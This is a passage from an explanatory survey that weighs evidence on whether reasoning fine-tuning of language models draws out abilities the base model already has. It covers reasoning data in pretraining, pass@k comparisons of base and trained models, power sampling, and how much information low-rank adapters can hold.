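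Developers also add worked solutions on purpose. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1 is a pretraining dataset of questions and answers in the format of supervised fine-tuning. It has 336 billion tokens, tens of thousands of times as many as the s1 training set, and about 56% of them are mathematics. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) describe the dataset in *Front-Loading Reasoning*. They say that developers increasingly include reasoning data in mid-training too, but publish little about it.

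Little is public about the Qwen models that LIMO and s1 started from, so the evidence there is indirect. The Qwen2.5 base models that Liu and colleagues tested always answered a bare question, whereas pretrained models often just continue its text. The mathematical version with 7 billion weights averaged 38.2% on five tests when given only the question, and 23.8% when the prompt also contained four worked examples, the traditional way to test a base model. Alibaba had used question-and-answer pairs from its chat data in pretraining the mathematical models, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the models trained on each question and answer as one continuous text. If so, their pretraining already included something very close to supervised fine-tuning.

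The phrases the models use also vary by family. Qwen2.5 often writes "double-check" and "re-evaluate", while Llama tends to write "think again". Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences in pretraining data. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm when the data is private.

### Adding reflective text to a model that lacks it

Experiments that change the data give better evidence than guesses about private corpora. Several groups have studied Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta base model that responds poorly to reinforcement learning, to find out what it lacks compared with Qwen2.5-3B.

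Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama with reinforcement learning on the number game Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Qwen already verified its work and backtracked before this training, while Llama rarely did either. Even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B backtracked little.

They then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown examples written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed backtracking, verification and other habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. It did just as well when all the examples had wrong answers, but stayed at 30–35% when the examples contained only meaningless filler of the same length. Llama therefore needed examples of these habits, not just extra room to write.

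To test whether pretraining data could have the same effect, Gandhi and colleagues selected web documents with and without these habits and had a Qwen model rewrite them all as a question, a train of thought and an answer. They then trained Llama on one set or the other, 8.3 million tokens each, before reinforcement learning on Countdown. Llama caught up with Qwen after training on the reflective documents but improved little after training on the others. Qwen wrote both sets in the same format and at the same length, so the habits probably made the difference.

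This result weakens the case for a strict version of the elicitation hypothesis. The reflective set was less than three times the size of the s1 set, yet training on it made Llama reflect, which it had almost never done before. Llama may already have had a very faint tendency to reflect, as every large model trained on the web probably does. But if a few million tokens can establish reflection in a model that barely reflects, we can't infer from the small size of the s1 or LIMO dataset that Qwen already reflected.

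In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), whose laboratory also produced LIMO, worked on the same Llama model with much more data. When they used reinforcement learning alone, Llama would state a final answer at once and then repeat itself until it ran out of space. They then tried mid-training the model on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages before reinforcement learning, and in some versions replaced a tenth of the text with worked solutions. Short solutions gave no further benefit after reinforcement learning. Long solutions, which could include reflection and backtracking, helped considerably but made reinforcement learning unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and runaway answer lengths.

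The quality of the web pages also mattered. Mid-training on the MegaMath-Web-Pro collection led to large gains after reinforcement learning, while FineMath-4plus led to hardly any. With up to 220 billion tokens of mid-training in total, the Llama models matched Qwen2.5 models of the same size after reinforcement learning. Long traces were therefore only part of what Llama had lacked, and much of the remaining improvement came from a far larger amount of good mathematical text.

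Worked solutions without reflection can help too. Liu and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on FineMath and then on questions and conventional solutions from NuminaMath. The resulting model averaged only 0.1% on their five tests, compared with 3.3% for the original Llama. After reinforcement learning, it reached 20.7% and the original reached 6.8%, so the earlier scores did not predict which model would end up better.

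### Reasoning data from the start of pretraining

These studies all modified a finished model. Akter and colleagues trained four models from scratch, each with 8 billion weights, on a trillion tokens apiece. One model's data was only general text, including mathematics and code. For the other three, a fifth of the text was reasoning data: the large NVIDIA dataset, 1.2 million long traces from strong teacher models, or both. They then fine-tuned all four models on the long traces.

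The averages before and after fine-tuning come from different sets of tests, so only the comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average before fine-tuning (%) | Average after fine-tuning (%) | Mathematics after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 | 42.8 |
| None, with twice the fine-tuning | 52.7 | 34.0 | 48.1 |
| Long traces | 55.0 | 37.3 | 50.5 |
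| Large mixed dataset | 64.1 | 46.7 | 60.8 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 | 64.7 |

After reinforcement learning, the gap was still wide. The model trained on both kinds of reasoning data scored 45.2% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12.3% for the model trained on neither.

Akter and colleagues overstate their result when they say it disproves the idea that a model can catch up through fine-tuning. Doubling the fine-tuning raised the first model's average by about four points and left it about three points behind the model pretrained on long traces, so more fine-tuning might have closed the gap. On science questions it was already slightly ahead. (The paper also reports 26.6% for the first model, which makes the gap look bigger, but 29.9% is the result with the same fine-tuning data as the other models.) The comparison is also unequal because the other models' pretraining included about 200 billion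 tokens of reasoning data.

The broad dataset clearly helped more in pretraining than the narrow one. The narrow dataset's 1.2 million long traces must have been repeated many times to fill 200 billion tokens, which may be why they added so little. In fine-tuning, however, the long traces worked much better than the broad dataset.

### How rare demonstrations could stay hidden

Pretraining on long traces can have an effect that ordinary tests don't detect until after fine-tuning. Two of the NVIDIA models differed only in whether their reasoning data included long traces, and their average scores were the same before fine-tuning. After identical fine-tuning, the one pretrained on the long traces scored four points higher. This is only one pair of models and the difference isn't huge, but it is what we would expect if fine-tuning revived something the model had learned earlier.

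Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, explain how a model could learn from rare demonstrations without showing it. In their main example, the model receives a list of numbers, each +1 or −1, and must give their product. A fraction p of the training examples are long and include the running product after each number. The rest are short and include only the answer.

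The long examples are easy to learn from, since each step is a single multiplication. The short ones are extremely hard, because the answer depends on every number at once. So the model learns to write correct long solutions, and it writes them about as often as they occurred in training. The rest of the time it gives a short answer, which is a coin toss. If we sample its answers at random, its accuracy is

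p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2.

Now suppose we always take the most probable next token, which is called greedy decoding. A long solution begins by copying the first number in the list, and a short answer happens to equal that number half the time. Once the model has written it, the probability that a long solution is under way is

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p),

and the probability that the answer is finished is (1 − p)/(1 + p). The first is larger only if p is more than one third. Below that, the model always stops early and does no better than chance, although it knows how to solve the problem. In experiments with 50 numbers and a quarter of the examples long, a small transformer was still at chance after more than ten million examples.

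Reinforcement learning fixes this quickly. In the simplest version, the model trains on its own correct answers. This keeps all of the long solutions but only half of the short ones, so each round doubles the odds of a long solution and raises their share from p to 2p/(1 + p). Starting from 5%, the share becomes 9.5%, 17.4%, 29.6% and 45.7%, passing the threshold in the fourth round. Starting from one in a million would take only 19 rounds, provided the model wrote enough answers to include some long ones.

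Tsilivis and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a Llama model on school word problems, only 5% of which included written reasoning. The model's accuracy levelled off below that of a model fine-tuned with reasoning in every example, then caught up rapidly under reinforcement learning. As training continued, its answers kept getting longer and stopped resembling the fine-tuning examples. The team thinks these later answers may reflect material from pretraining.

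Their theory is about reinforcement learning, but the threshold suggests that a small supervised set could have the same effect. A few hundred long examples might shift a model from mostly short answers to mostly long ones without teaching it any step of the solution. Real traces are messier than running products, though. The long solutions in this task's training data are always correct and solve exactly the problem in the test, unlike the occasional forum post in which someone changes their mind.

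### Reviving earlier supervised learning

If the base model has already trained on reasoning traces, fine-tuning on a later set of 800 may revive what it learned from that earlier supervised training. That would still be elicitation, since the ability was there before the last round of fine-tuning. But the model would have learned the ability from a far larger set of worked examples, rather than from ordinary web pages as the comparison with LIMA suggests.

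Another NVIDIA result shows how strong this effect might be. Akter and colleagues took the model pretrained on the large mixed dataset and fine-tuned it on samples from that same dataset. It averaged 28.4% on mathematics, compared with 61.0% when they used only the answers longer than 4,096 tokens. The model had probably seen much of this text before, so the choice of which old material to repeat made a difference of more than 30 points. However, both versions used millions of samples, so we can't infer what a few hundred would do.

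LIMO and s1 both fine-tuned Qwen2.5, which came out before R1 and so can't have trained on R1's traces. But it may well have trained on many other model-written worked solutions, and the version both papers used had already been through Alibaba's instruction tuning. A model without that training might gain much less from the same few hundred traces. That may be why Qwen1.5 and InternLM2.5 gained little from traces that greatly improved newer Qwen models, although the first two models could also have been weaker in mathematics generally.

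Pretraining doesn't strictly need to contain reasoning traces for a model to learn to write them. Shen and colleagues pretrained chess models only on the moves of human games, with no reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Compared with fine-tuning on the solutions alone, this made the larger models more likely to solve a puzzle in at least one of 16 attempts, especially when the puzzle was hard. The continuations came from a pretrained chess model, so they contained little new chess. Instead, the models learned to lay out the alternatives and compare them, and they did this better after longer pretraining. They had far more than a few hundred examples, though, as there were 156,000 training puzzles in total.

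Newer base models make the original question harder to study. As developers put more reasoning data into pretraining and mid-training, it should take fewer examples to bring out long reasoning, and experiments like LIMO will look increasingly like elicitation. These experiments will also provide less evidence about what a model can learn from ordinary text.

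## Can the base model reach the answers if sampled often enough?

If fine-tuning adds no new abilities, the base model should solve the same problems as the fine-tuned model when given enough attempts. Researchers have tested this repeatedly on models trained with reinforcement learning and found it nearly true. They have run far fewer tests on models trained on a teacher model's traces, and the results so far look different.

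### How pass@k works

The usual measure is pass@k, or coverage, which is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The score on a test is the average over its problems, which is ordinary accuracy when k = 1. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

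Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include a correct one. For example, if one of four answers is correct, a random pair includes it half the time.

One model can have higher accuracy than another but lower coverage. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with two imaginary models and three problems.

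| Problem | Model A, 1 attempt (%) | Model B, 1 attempt (%) | Model A, 256 attempts (%) | Model B, 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 90 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Third | 0.3 | 50 | 53.7 | 100 |
| Average | 60.1 | 50 | 84.6 | 100 |

Model A scores higher with one attempt per problem because it solves two of the three problems very reliably, though it almost never solves the third. With two attempts, Model B scores higher, 75% to 66%.

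On any single problem, a higher p means a higher pass@k for every k. So if a base model really overtakes its fine-tuned version on a test, fine-tuning must have lowered p on at least one problem. It means less if the two scores only converge, because a language model's p is never exactly zero, so pass@k approaches 100% on every problem as k grows. The comparison therefore needs a limit on attempts, as in Li and Liu's accessible support.

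### Reinforcement learning and coverage

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up as the number of samples grew and usually overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 samples per problem.

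They also tracked this over a single training run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection, then tested it on 821 others and on MATH500.

| Training updates | Omni-MATH, pass@1 (%) | Omni-MATH, pass@256 (%) | MATH500, pass@1 (%) | MATH500, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
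| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among the base model's 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, and that the base model limits which problems the trained model can solve.

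All six reinforcement learning algorithms compared in the paper reached a slightly higher pass@256 on MATH500 than the base model did, by at most six problems out of 500. This is better described as a tie than a win for the base model. The paper also argues that the base model would readily have written the trained model's answers, but this part of the analysis covers only two AIME problems.

Kim and colleagues explain how reinforcement learning could make a model less likely to solve hard problems. When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, that problem provides no training signal. The easier problems in the batch then determine how the weights change, and those changes can make correct answers to the hard problem even rarer.

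Pass@k can also stay flat while a model's solutions improve, since it measures only whether a right answer appeared. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on its own correct answers, up to eight per training question, and its accuracy on MATH500 rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they fine-tuned the same model on correct answers from a version trained with reinforcement learning, it reached 74.2%, almost matching that version's 74.8%. If reinforcement learning only made the model favour correct answers it could already produce, fine-tuning on those answers should have worked about as well as reinforcement learning.

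Taking 256 samples per question can't establish that the base model never gives a certain kind of response, so Kim and colleagues go too far when they infer that reinforcement learning produced good responses that the base model couldn't. Some of the base model's correct answers may also have come from poor reasoning, and reinforcement learning repeats its selection over many rounds. Still, the trained model's answers clearly contained something that a single round of selection didn't supply.

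### Lucky guesses and the choice of k

At k = 256, random guessing would solve an AIME problem with probability 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or 22.6%, so on average it would get nearly seven of a year's 30 problems right. Models can guess better than that, and one that could narrow the answer to a hundred candidates would guess it correctly at least once 92% of the time.

Guessing probably helps the base model more than the trained one because the base model's answers vary more. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) counted the different final answers in 16 attempts at each AIME problem. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 9.4 and its RL-trained version averaged 8.0. When neither model can solve a problem, the one that gives more different answers has a better chance of hitting the right one.

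Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by removing the AIME problems that the model could occasionally get right without showing any working, which left 18, and reading the successful solutions to the hardest of these. The base model had solved seven of the hardest problems. One case was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one sound solution. The trained model had solved six, four of them soundly. These numbers are small, but they suggest that guessing isn't the main explanation for the base model's success. The base models also caught up with the trained models on programming problems, which is better evidence because a lucky guess will almost never pass a set of tests.

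The conclusion can depend on how many times researchers sample the models. Zhang and colleagues tested two base models and their RL-trained versions on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

| Attempts per problem | Qwen3-4B, base (%) | Qwen3-4B, after RL (%) | Qwen3-8B, base (%) | Qwen3-8B, after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 28.3 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 50.1 |
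| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 57.4 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 68.3 | 66.8 |

After 64 attempts, the smaller trained model still led by almost 9 points, nearly as much as at the start. Anyone who stopped there would have reported that reinforcement learning had expanded what the model could solve. Stopping at 256 attempts is also arbitrary, because the base models' scores were still rising quickly, and some of that rise may come from guessing.

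### Does distillation need new knowledge to expand coverage?

Yue and colleagues got a different result with distillation. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning that base model on 800,000 responses from R1. The distilled model solved more problems than the base model at every number of samples per problem they tested. They conclude that a model can learn new reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher.

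Kim and colleagues point out that 800,000 responses could also contain a lot of new mathematics, so they tried to teach a student model only the reasoning patterns. They had the student, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, answer each of the 7,500 training questions in MATH, the larger collection that MATH500 comes from, 256 times, and discarded every question the student never solved. A stronger model, QwQ-32B, then wrote eight solutions to each remaining question, and they fine-tuned the student on up to four correct solutions per question.

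This raised accuracy on MATH500 from 60% to 68%. The student also beat its base model at small k on both MATH500 and the 2025 AIME, but the base model caught up and then overtook it as k increased. The gap also closed for a student with 3 billion weights. However, the 1.5-billion-weight model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 reached 70.0% (21 problems) on the 2025 AIME at k = 256, compared with 56.7% (17 problems) for the base model. The base model's score was still 56.7% at k = 512.

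The two students also differed on problems that the base model rarely solved. The base model solved 18 MATH500 problems between one and four times in 256 attempts. The student trained only on solvable questions never solved seven of them, while DeepSeek's never solved two. Some of those failures are probably due to chance. Even without further training, a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of never solving it in another 256.

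Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation expands coverage only when it brings new knowledge, but their experiment doesn't establish this because the students also had different teachers and amounts of training data. One student learned from 800,000 R1 responses and the other from at most about 29,000 QwQ-32B responses, so the second may have had too little training to expand its coverage.

The filter removed only about 210 of the 7,500 training questions, because the base model solved the other 97.2% at least once. Even when the base model can solve a question, the teacher's solution can still use a theorem the base model has never seen.

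The student also may not have learned the teacher's way of reasoning very well. It gained 8 points on MATH500, while the same base model gained nearly 12 when trained on answers from its RL-trained version. A better test would train two students on the same number of traces from one teacher, using questions the base model can solve for one student and questions it can't solve for the other.

Unequal limits on answer length also complicate these comparisons. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) report that the architecture of the Qwen2.5-Math models restricts them to 4,096 tokens, so they used that limit for the base models and one about four times as long, 16,000 tokens, for the students distilled from R1. They also report that the code Yue and colleagues published capped answers at 4,096 tokens, although Yue and colleagues' paper gives a limit of 16,384.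 A cap that low would have held the distilled student back, so its true lead may have been larger.

### Students trained on about a thousand traces

None of these students resembles LIMO or s1, and there seem to be no published pass@k curves for either of those models. The closest result is in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025). Hu, Lu and colleagues had R1 write one solution to each of 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on all the solutions, right or wrong. They compared the base and fine-tuned models on later exams, including a 2025 contest from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

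| Test | Base, 1 attempt (%) | Student, 1 attempt (%) | Base, 8 attempts (%) | Student, 8 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 61.2 | 46.9 | 82.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 50.0 | 27.9 | 74.7 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 1.9 | 34.6 | 10.0 | 65.0 |

The student did better with one attempt than the base model did with eight. On the two 2025 contests, its lead even grew with more attempts. On HMMT, for example, the lead rose from about 33 points to 55.

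Eight attempts are far too few to settle the question, though. Hu and colleagues also tested DAPO-32B, which other researchers had trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning. With eight attempts per problem (k = 8), it led the base model by 24 points on the 2024 AIME. But when Yue and colleagues sampled many more answers on that exam, the base model overtook it. The student trained on 920 traces had a larger lead of 36 points, but that lead might also shrink or disappear with more samples.

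The student's answers were also 12 to 17 times as long as the base model's, so a comparison at equal total tokens on the 2024 AIME would set the student's single-attempt score of 61.2% against the base model's score after about 12 attempts. The base model had already reached 46.9% after eight, so the gap would be much smaller than the one in the table. On HMMT, the base model would have to improve a great deal between eight and 17 attempts to match the student's 34.6%.

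This experiment answers one doubt about LIMO and s1, which is whether their gains depended on the instruction-tuned models they started from. Hu and colleagues say such models have typically been through reinforcement learning as well. They used the base version instead, and it still gained 44 points on the 2024 AIME. Instruction tuning therefore wasn't necessary for a large gain, although the base version may have seen worked solutions in pretraining.

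Matsutani and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on the s1.1 traces. They sampled 256 answers to each problem in three contests and grouped answers with similar text. The fine-tuned model produced more distinct correct solutions than the base model. Models distilled from R1 showed the same pattern, and the researchers take this as evidence that fine-tuning teaches new strategies. But a model that is right more often will usually produce more distinct correct solutions, and long answers have more room to differ in wording. Pass@k also counts a problem only once, however many correct solutions the model finds, and the paper gives no pass@k curve for the model trained on s1.1.

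Fine-tuning on examples doesn't always increase coverage. *TailSFT* (2026) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can lower a model's estimated pass@16 on problems that the base model already solves some of the time, and proposes filtering the examples to limit the loss. *LP-SFT* (2026) offers the explanation that training on one solution raises its probability at the expense of other reasonable continuations, so pass@1 can hold steady while pass@k falls. A student trained on 800 traces could lose some of the base model's solutions this way while gaining others. An average score wouldn't show this, so a proper test has to list which problems each model solves.

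### Drawing better answers from the base model

Repeated sampling can show that a base model sometimes produces a right answer, but someone still has to pick that answer out from the wrong ones. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) looked for a way to get better answers on the first attempt without training, a teacher or an answer key. Any gain from such a method must come from what the base model already contains.

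Their method, power sampling, favours answers to which the base model assigns a high probability. If the base model gives a complete answer x the probability p(x), power sampling aims to draw x with probability proportional to p(x)^α, where α is greater than 1. They used α = 4, which makes an answer that was twice as likely as another 16 times as likely. Reinforcement learning does the same kind of reweighting, but it uses a reward instead of the probability the model assigns to an answer.

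Sampling at low temperature, a common setting, does something similar, but one token at a time. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, and another leads to two different answers with probabilities of 30% each. With α = 4, low temperature picks the second opening 84% of the time, because it uses only the probability of the next step, which is 60% for that opening. Power sampling uses the probabilities of complete answers, so it picks the first opening 61% of the time. This could help in mathematics, where a step may look natural but lead only to muddled solutions.

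Calculating these probabilities exactly would require going through every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate them with a program that writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, the program goes back to a random point and rewrites the text from there. It keeps either the old or the new version, favoring the one to which the base model assigns a higher probability. It does this ten times per block. For a typical MATH500 answer, this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

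The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and for a version of it trained by reinforcement learning on MATH problems. HumanEval is a set of programming tasks.

| Method | MATH500 (%) | HumanEval (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

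On MATH500, power sampling closed 87% of the gap between ordinary sampling and reinforcement learning. It also kept the base model's variety, matching its pass@k at high k. But low temperature alone, which takes no extra compute, closed 67% of the gap. Karan and Du's most dramatic result, a lead of almost 60 points over reinforcement learning on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is less impressive because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

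Power sampling works less well on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base with the same main settings but allowed up to 8,192 tokens. It raised accuracy on MATH500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. The gain was much smaller than Karan and Du's partly because the baseline already used a fairly low temperature. With eight attempts per problem, the model solved 400 of the 500 problems using power sampling, compared with 408 using ordinary sampling.

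Power sampling did not consistently improve scores on the AIME. With the 4-billion-weight model, it scored 9.6% on the 2024 exam and 13.8% on the 2025 exam, compared with 16.7% and 13.3% for always taking the most likely token. With the 8-billion-weight model, power sampling scored lower than always taking the most likely token on both exams.

We would expect this if likely answers are often right on MATH500 but usually wrong on the AIME. Raising probabilities to the fourth power makes a rare answer rarer, even when it is correct. Unlike power sampling, reinforcement learning can use an answer key to pick out a rare correct answer.

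The sampler itself may also be at fault. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised the share of AIME answers ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the original method wastes effort by rewriting from random points, because the choices that matter are concentrated at a few uncertain ones. They propose rewriting around those points instead. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes another version that is 7 to 40 times faster and does at least as well as the original in 13 of 16 comparisons. Those comparisons use MATH500 and other tests easier than the AIME, so they don't resolve Zhang and colleagues' objection.

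A much simpler change, making the base model start its answers with "Alright", did help on the AIME. The RL-trained version of Qwen3-4B nearly always started that way. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model do the same, its accuracy on the 120 problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. Starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's score varied by about two points between runs, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

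They then let the trained model choose the next token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of the time, and the base model wrote everything else. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, and the trained model alone solved 61.4%. The base model could evidently carry out most of a solution once the trained model had made a few of the choices. It was worse at making those choices itself. When Zhang and colleagues kept the "Alright" opening but used the base model's first choice wherever the two models differed, accuracy was 14.7%.

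## How small a change to the weights is enough?

Researchers can limit how much fine-tuning changes a model by training a small set of weights and freezing the rest. If this still produces most of the usual gain, it seems to support elicitation, because a change too small to hold a skill must draw on one the model already had. This argument works only if the change is too small to hold the skill, and the adapters researchers have trained on reasoning traces hold more information than their size suggests.

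### Low-rank adapters

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. Each matrix W turns one list of numbers, x, into another, Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry in W. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves W frozen and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + AB.

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. The number r is the adapter's rank, and the adapter has r(d + k) trained numbers. At rank 1, A is a single column and B is a single row, so Bx is one number. The adapter multiplies A by that number and adds the result to the output. A rank-1 adapter can therefore respond to one pattern in the input and push the output in one direction.

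Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers with seven such matrices in each. One of the seven has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or 26.2 million entries. A rank-1 adapter for it has 5,120 + 5,120 = 10,240 trained numbers, about 0.04% of the number of entries in the matrix. Rank-1 adapters for all seven matrices in every layer have about 8.4 million trained numbers in total, compared with 32.8 billion weights in the whole model.

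### A rank-1 adapter trained on 1,000 traces

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained it for five epochs on s1.1, which pairs the 1,000 s1 questions with traces written by R1. For comparison, they also fine-tuned all of the model's weights.

| Test | Before (%) | Rank-1 adapter (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) | Share of the gain recovered (%) |
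|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73 |
| MATH500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90 |

The adapter solved three fewer AIME problems, six fewer MATH500 problems and two fewer GPQA questions than full fine-tuning. These tests are noisy, so full fine-tuning may not have been better.

Low-rank adapters fall behind full fine-tuning when there is more data. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on two large datasets, one of chat instructions and one of reasoning traces. High-rank adapters reduced the training loss as fast as full fine-tuning did. Low-rank adapters kept up at first, then learned more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner they slowed. They were probably running out of capacity, which suggests that an adapter takes in a good deal of information from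 its training data.

### Could the adapter hold the traces?

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured how much adapters can store by training them on noise. Each training sequence was 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048, so each token carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and each sequence carried 704. Knowing English or mathematics doesn't help predict random tokens, so if the model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits after training, the adapter must be storing the difference.

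A rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1.15 million trained parameters, fewer than 0.1% as many as the model has. It stored 94% of the information in 3,200 random sequences, or about 2.1 million bits. Because the sequences were random, the model could not have contained this information before. So an adapter that is a tiny fraction of the model's size can add a lot of new information.

On two Qwen2.5 models, rank-1 adapters stored between 2.0 and 2.5 bits per trained parameter, and this figure was still rising when training stopped. At 2 bits per parameter, the 8.4 million parameters in Ward and colleagues' adapter could hold about 17 million bits.

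Ward and colleagues put the training data at roughly 10 million tokens. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that a language model needs about 1 bit per token to encode typical training text, because it can already predict much of the text. At that rate, the 1,000 traces come to about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, which is less than the adapter could hold.

Both figures are rough. Tan and colleagues tested no model larger than 1.5 billion weights, and storing R1's traces may take more or less than 1 bit per token. Five passes through the data were also probably too few for the adapter to memorise the traces word for word. But a skill learned from the traces should take up less room than the traces, so the adapter isn't too small to hold one. The small share of weights that Ward and colleagues trained is therefore very weak evidence that the model could already reason this way.

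The same problem affects attempts to compress the weight changes after fine-tuning. Other researchers have compressed the difference between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version to about 1 bit per weight, and taken this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that a fine-tuning dataset can be much smaller than 1 bit per weight. Their largest dataset was about 30 million bits, while 1 bit for each weight of their smallest model would be 3 billion bits.

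### Thirteen trained numbers

Some experiments use changes that are too small to hold the training data. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands of weights recovered 95%. At 2 bits each, 10,000 weights would hold only 2.5 kilobytes. The random choice also matters, because if the researchers had searched for the best hundred weights among billions, the choice itself could have encoded something about the task.

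*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* introduced an even smaller adapter called TinyLoRA. For each matrix W, the method finds the two input patterns to which the matrix responds most strongly and the output directions that go with them. It then changes W by remixing these:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

Here U, Σ and V describe the strong directions, and each P is a small, fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many weight matrices can share. With 13 of these numbers at 16 bits each, the whole change takes up 26 bytes.

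The researchers trained such adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised fine-tuning.

| Trained numbers | GSM8K after reinforcement learning (%) | GSM8K after supervised fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

A very short message can contain something new. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers fits into 17 characters of Python, `while b:a,b=b,a%b`. Someone who can find a remainder but has never seen the method would learn something from it. The line is short because Python already defines the operations it uses, and a pretrained model could likewise supply the operations that a small adapter uses.

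But a programmer can choose any 17 characters, whereas TinyLoRA can only adjust 13 random mixtures of directions that were already prominent in the model. It would be quite a coincidence if adjusting them could add a missing procedure. More likely, many different small changes produce the same improvement because the model was already close to it. The 13-number result is therefore much better evidence for elicitation than the rank-1 result.

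Training the 13 numbers may have elicited fairly little, though. Before this training, the same model scores 76% on GSM8K in this comparison and 88.2% in another of the paper's tables, whose baseline comes from a different group's evaluation. That 12-point gap suggests that answer format or test settings account for some of the 15-point gain. Supervised fine-tuning of 120 numbers didn't reach the 88.2% baseline.

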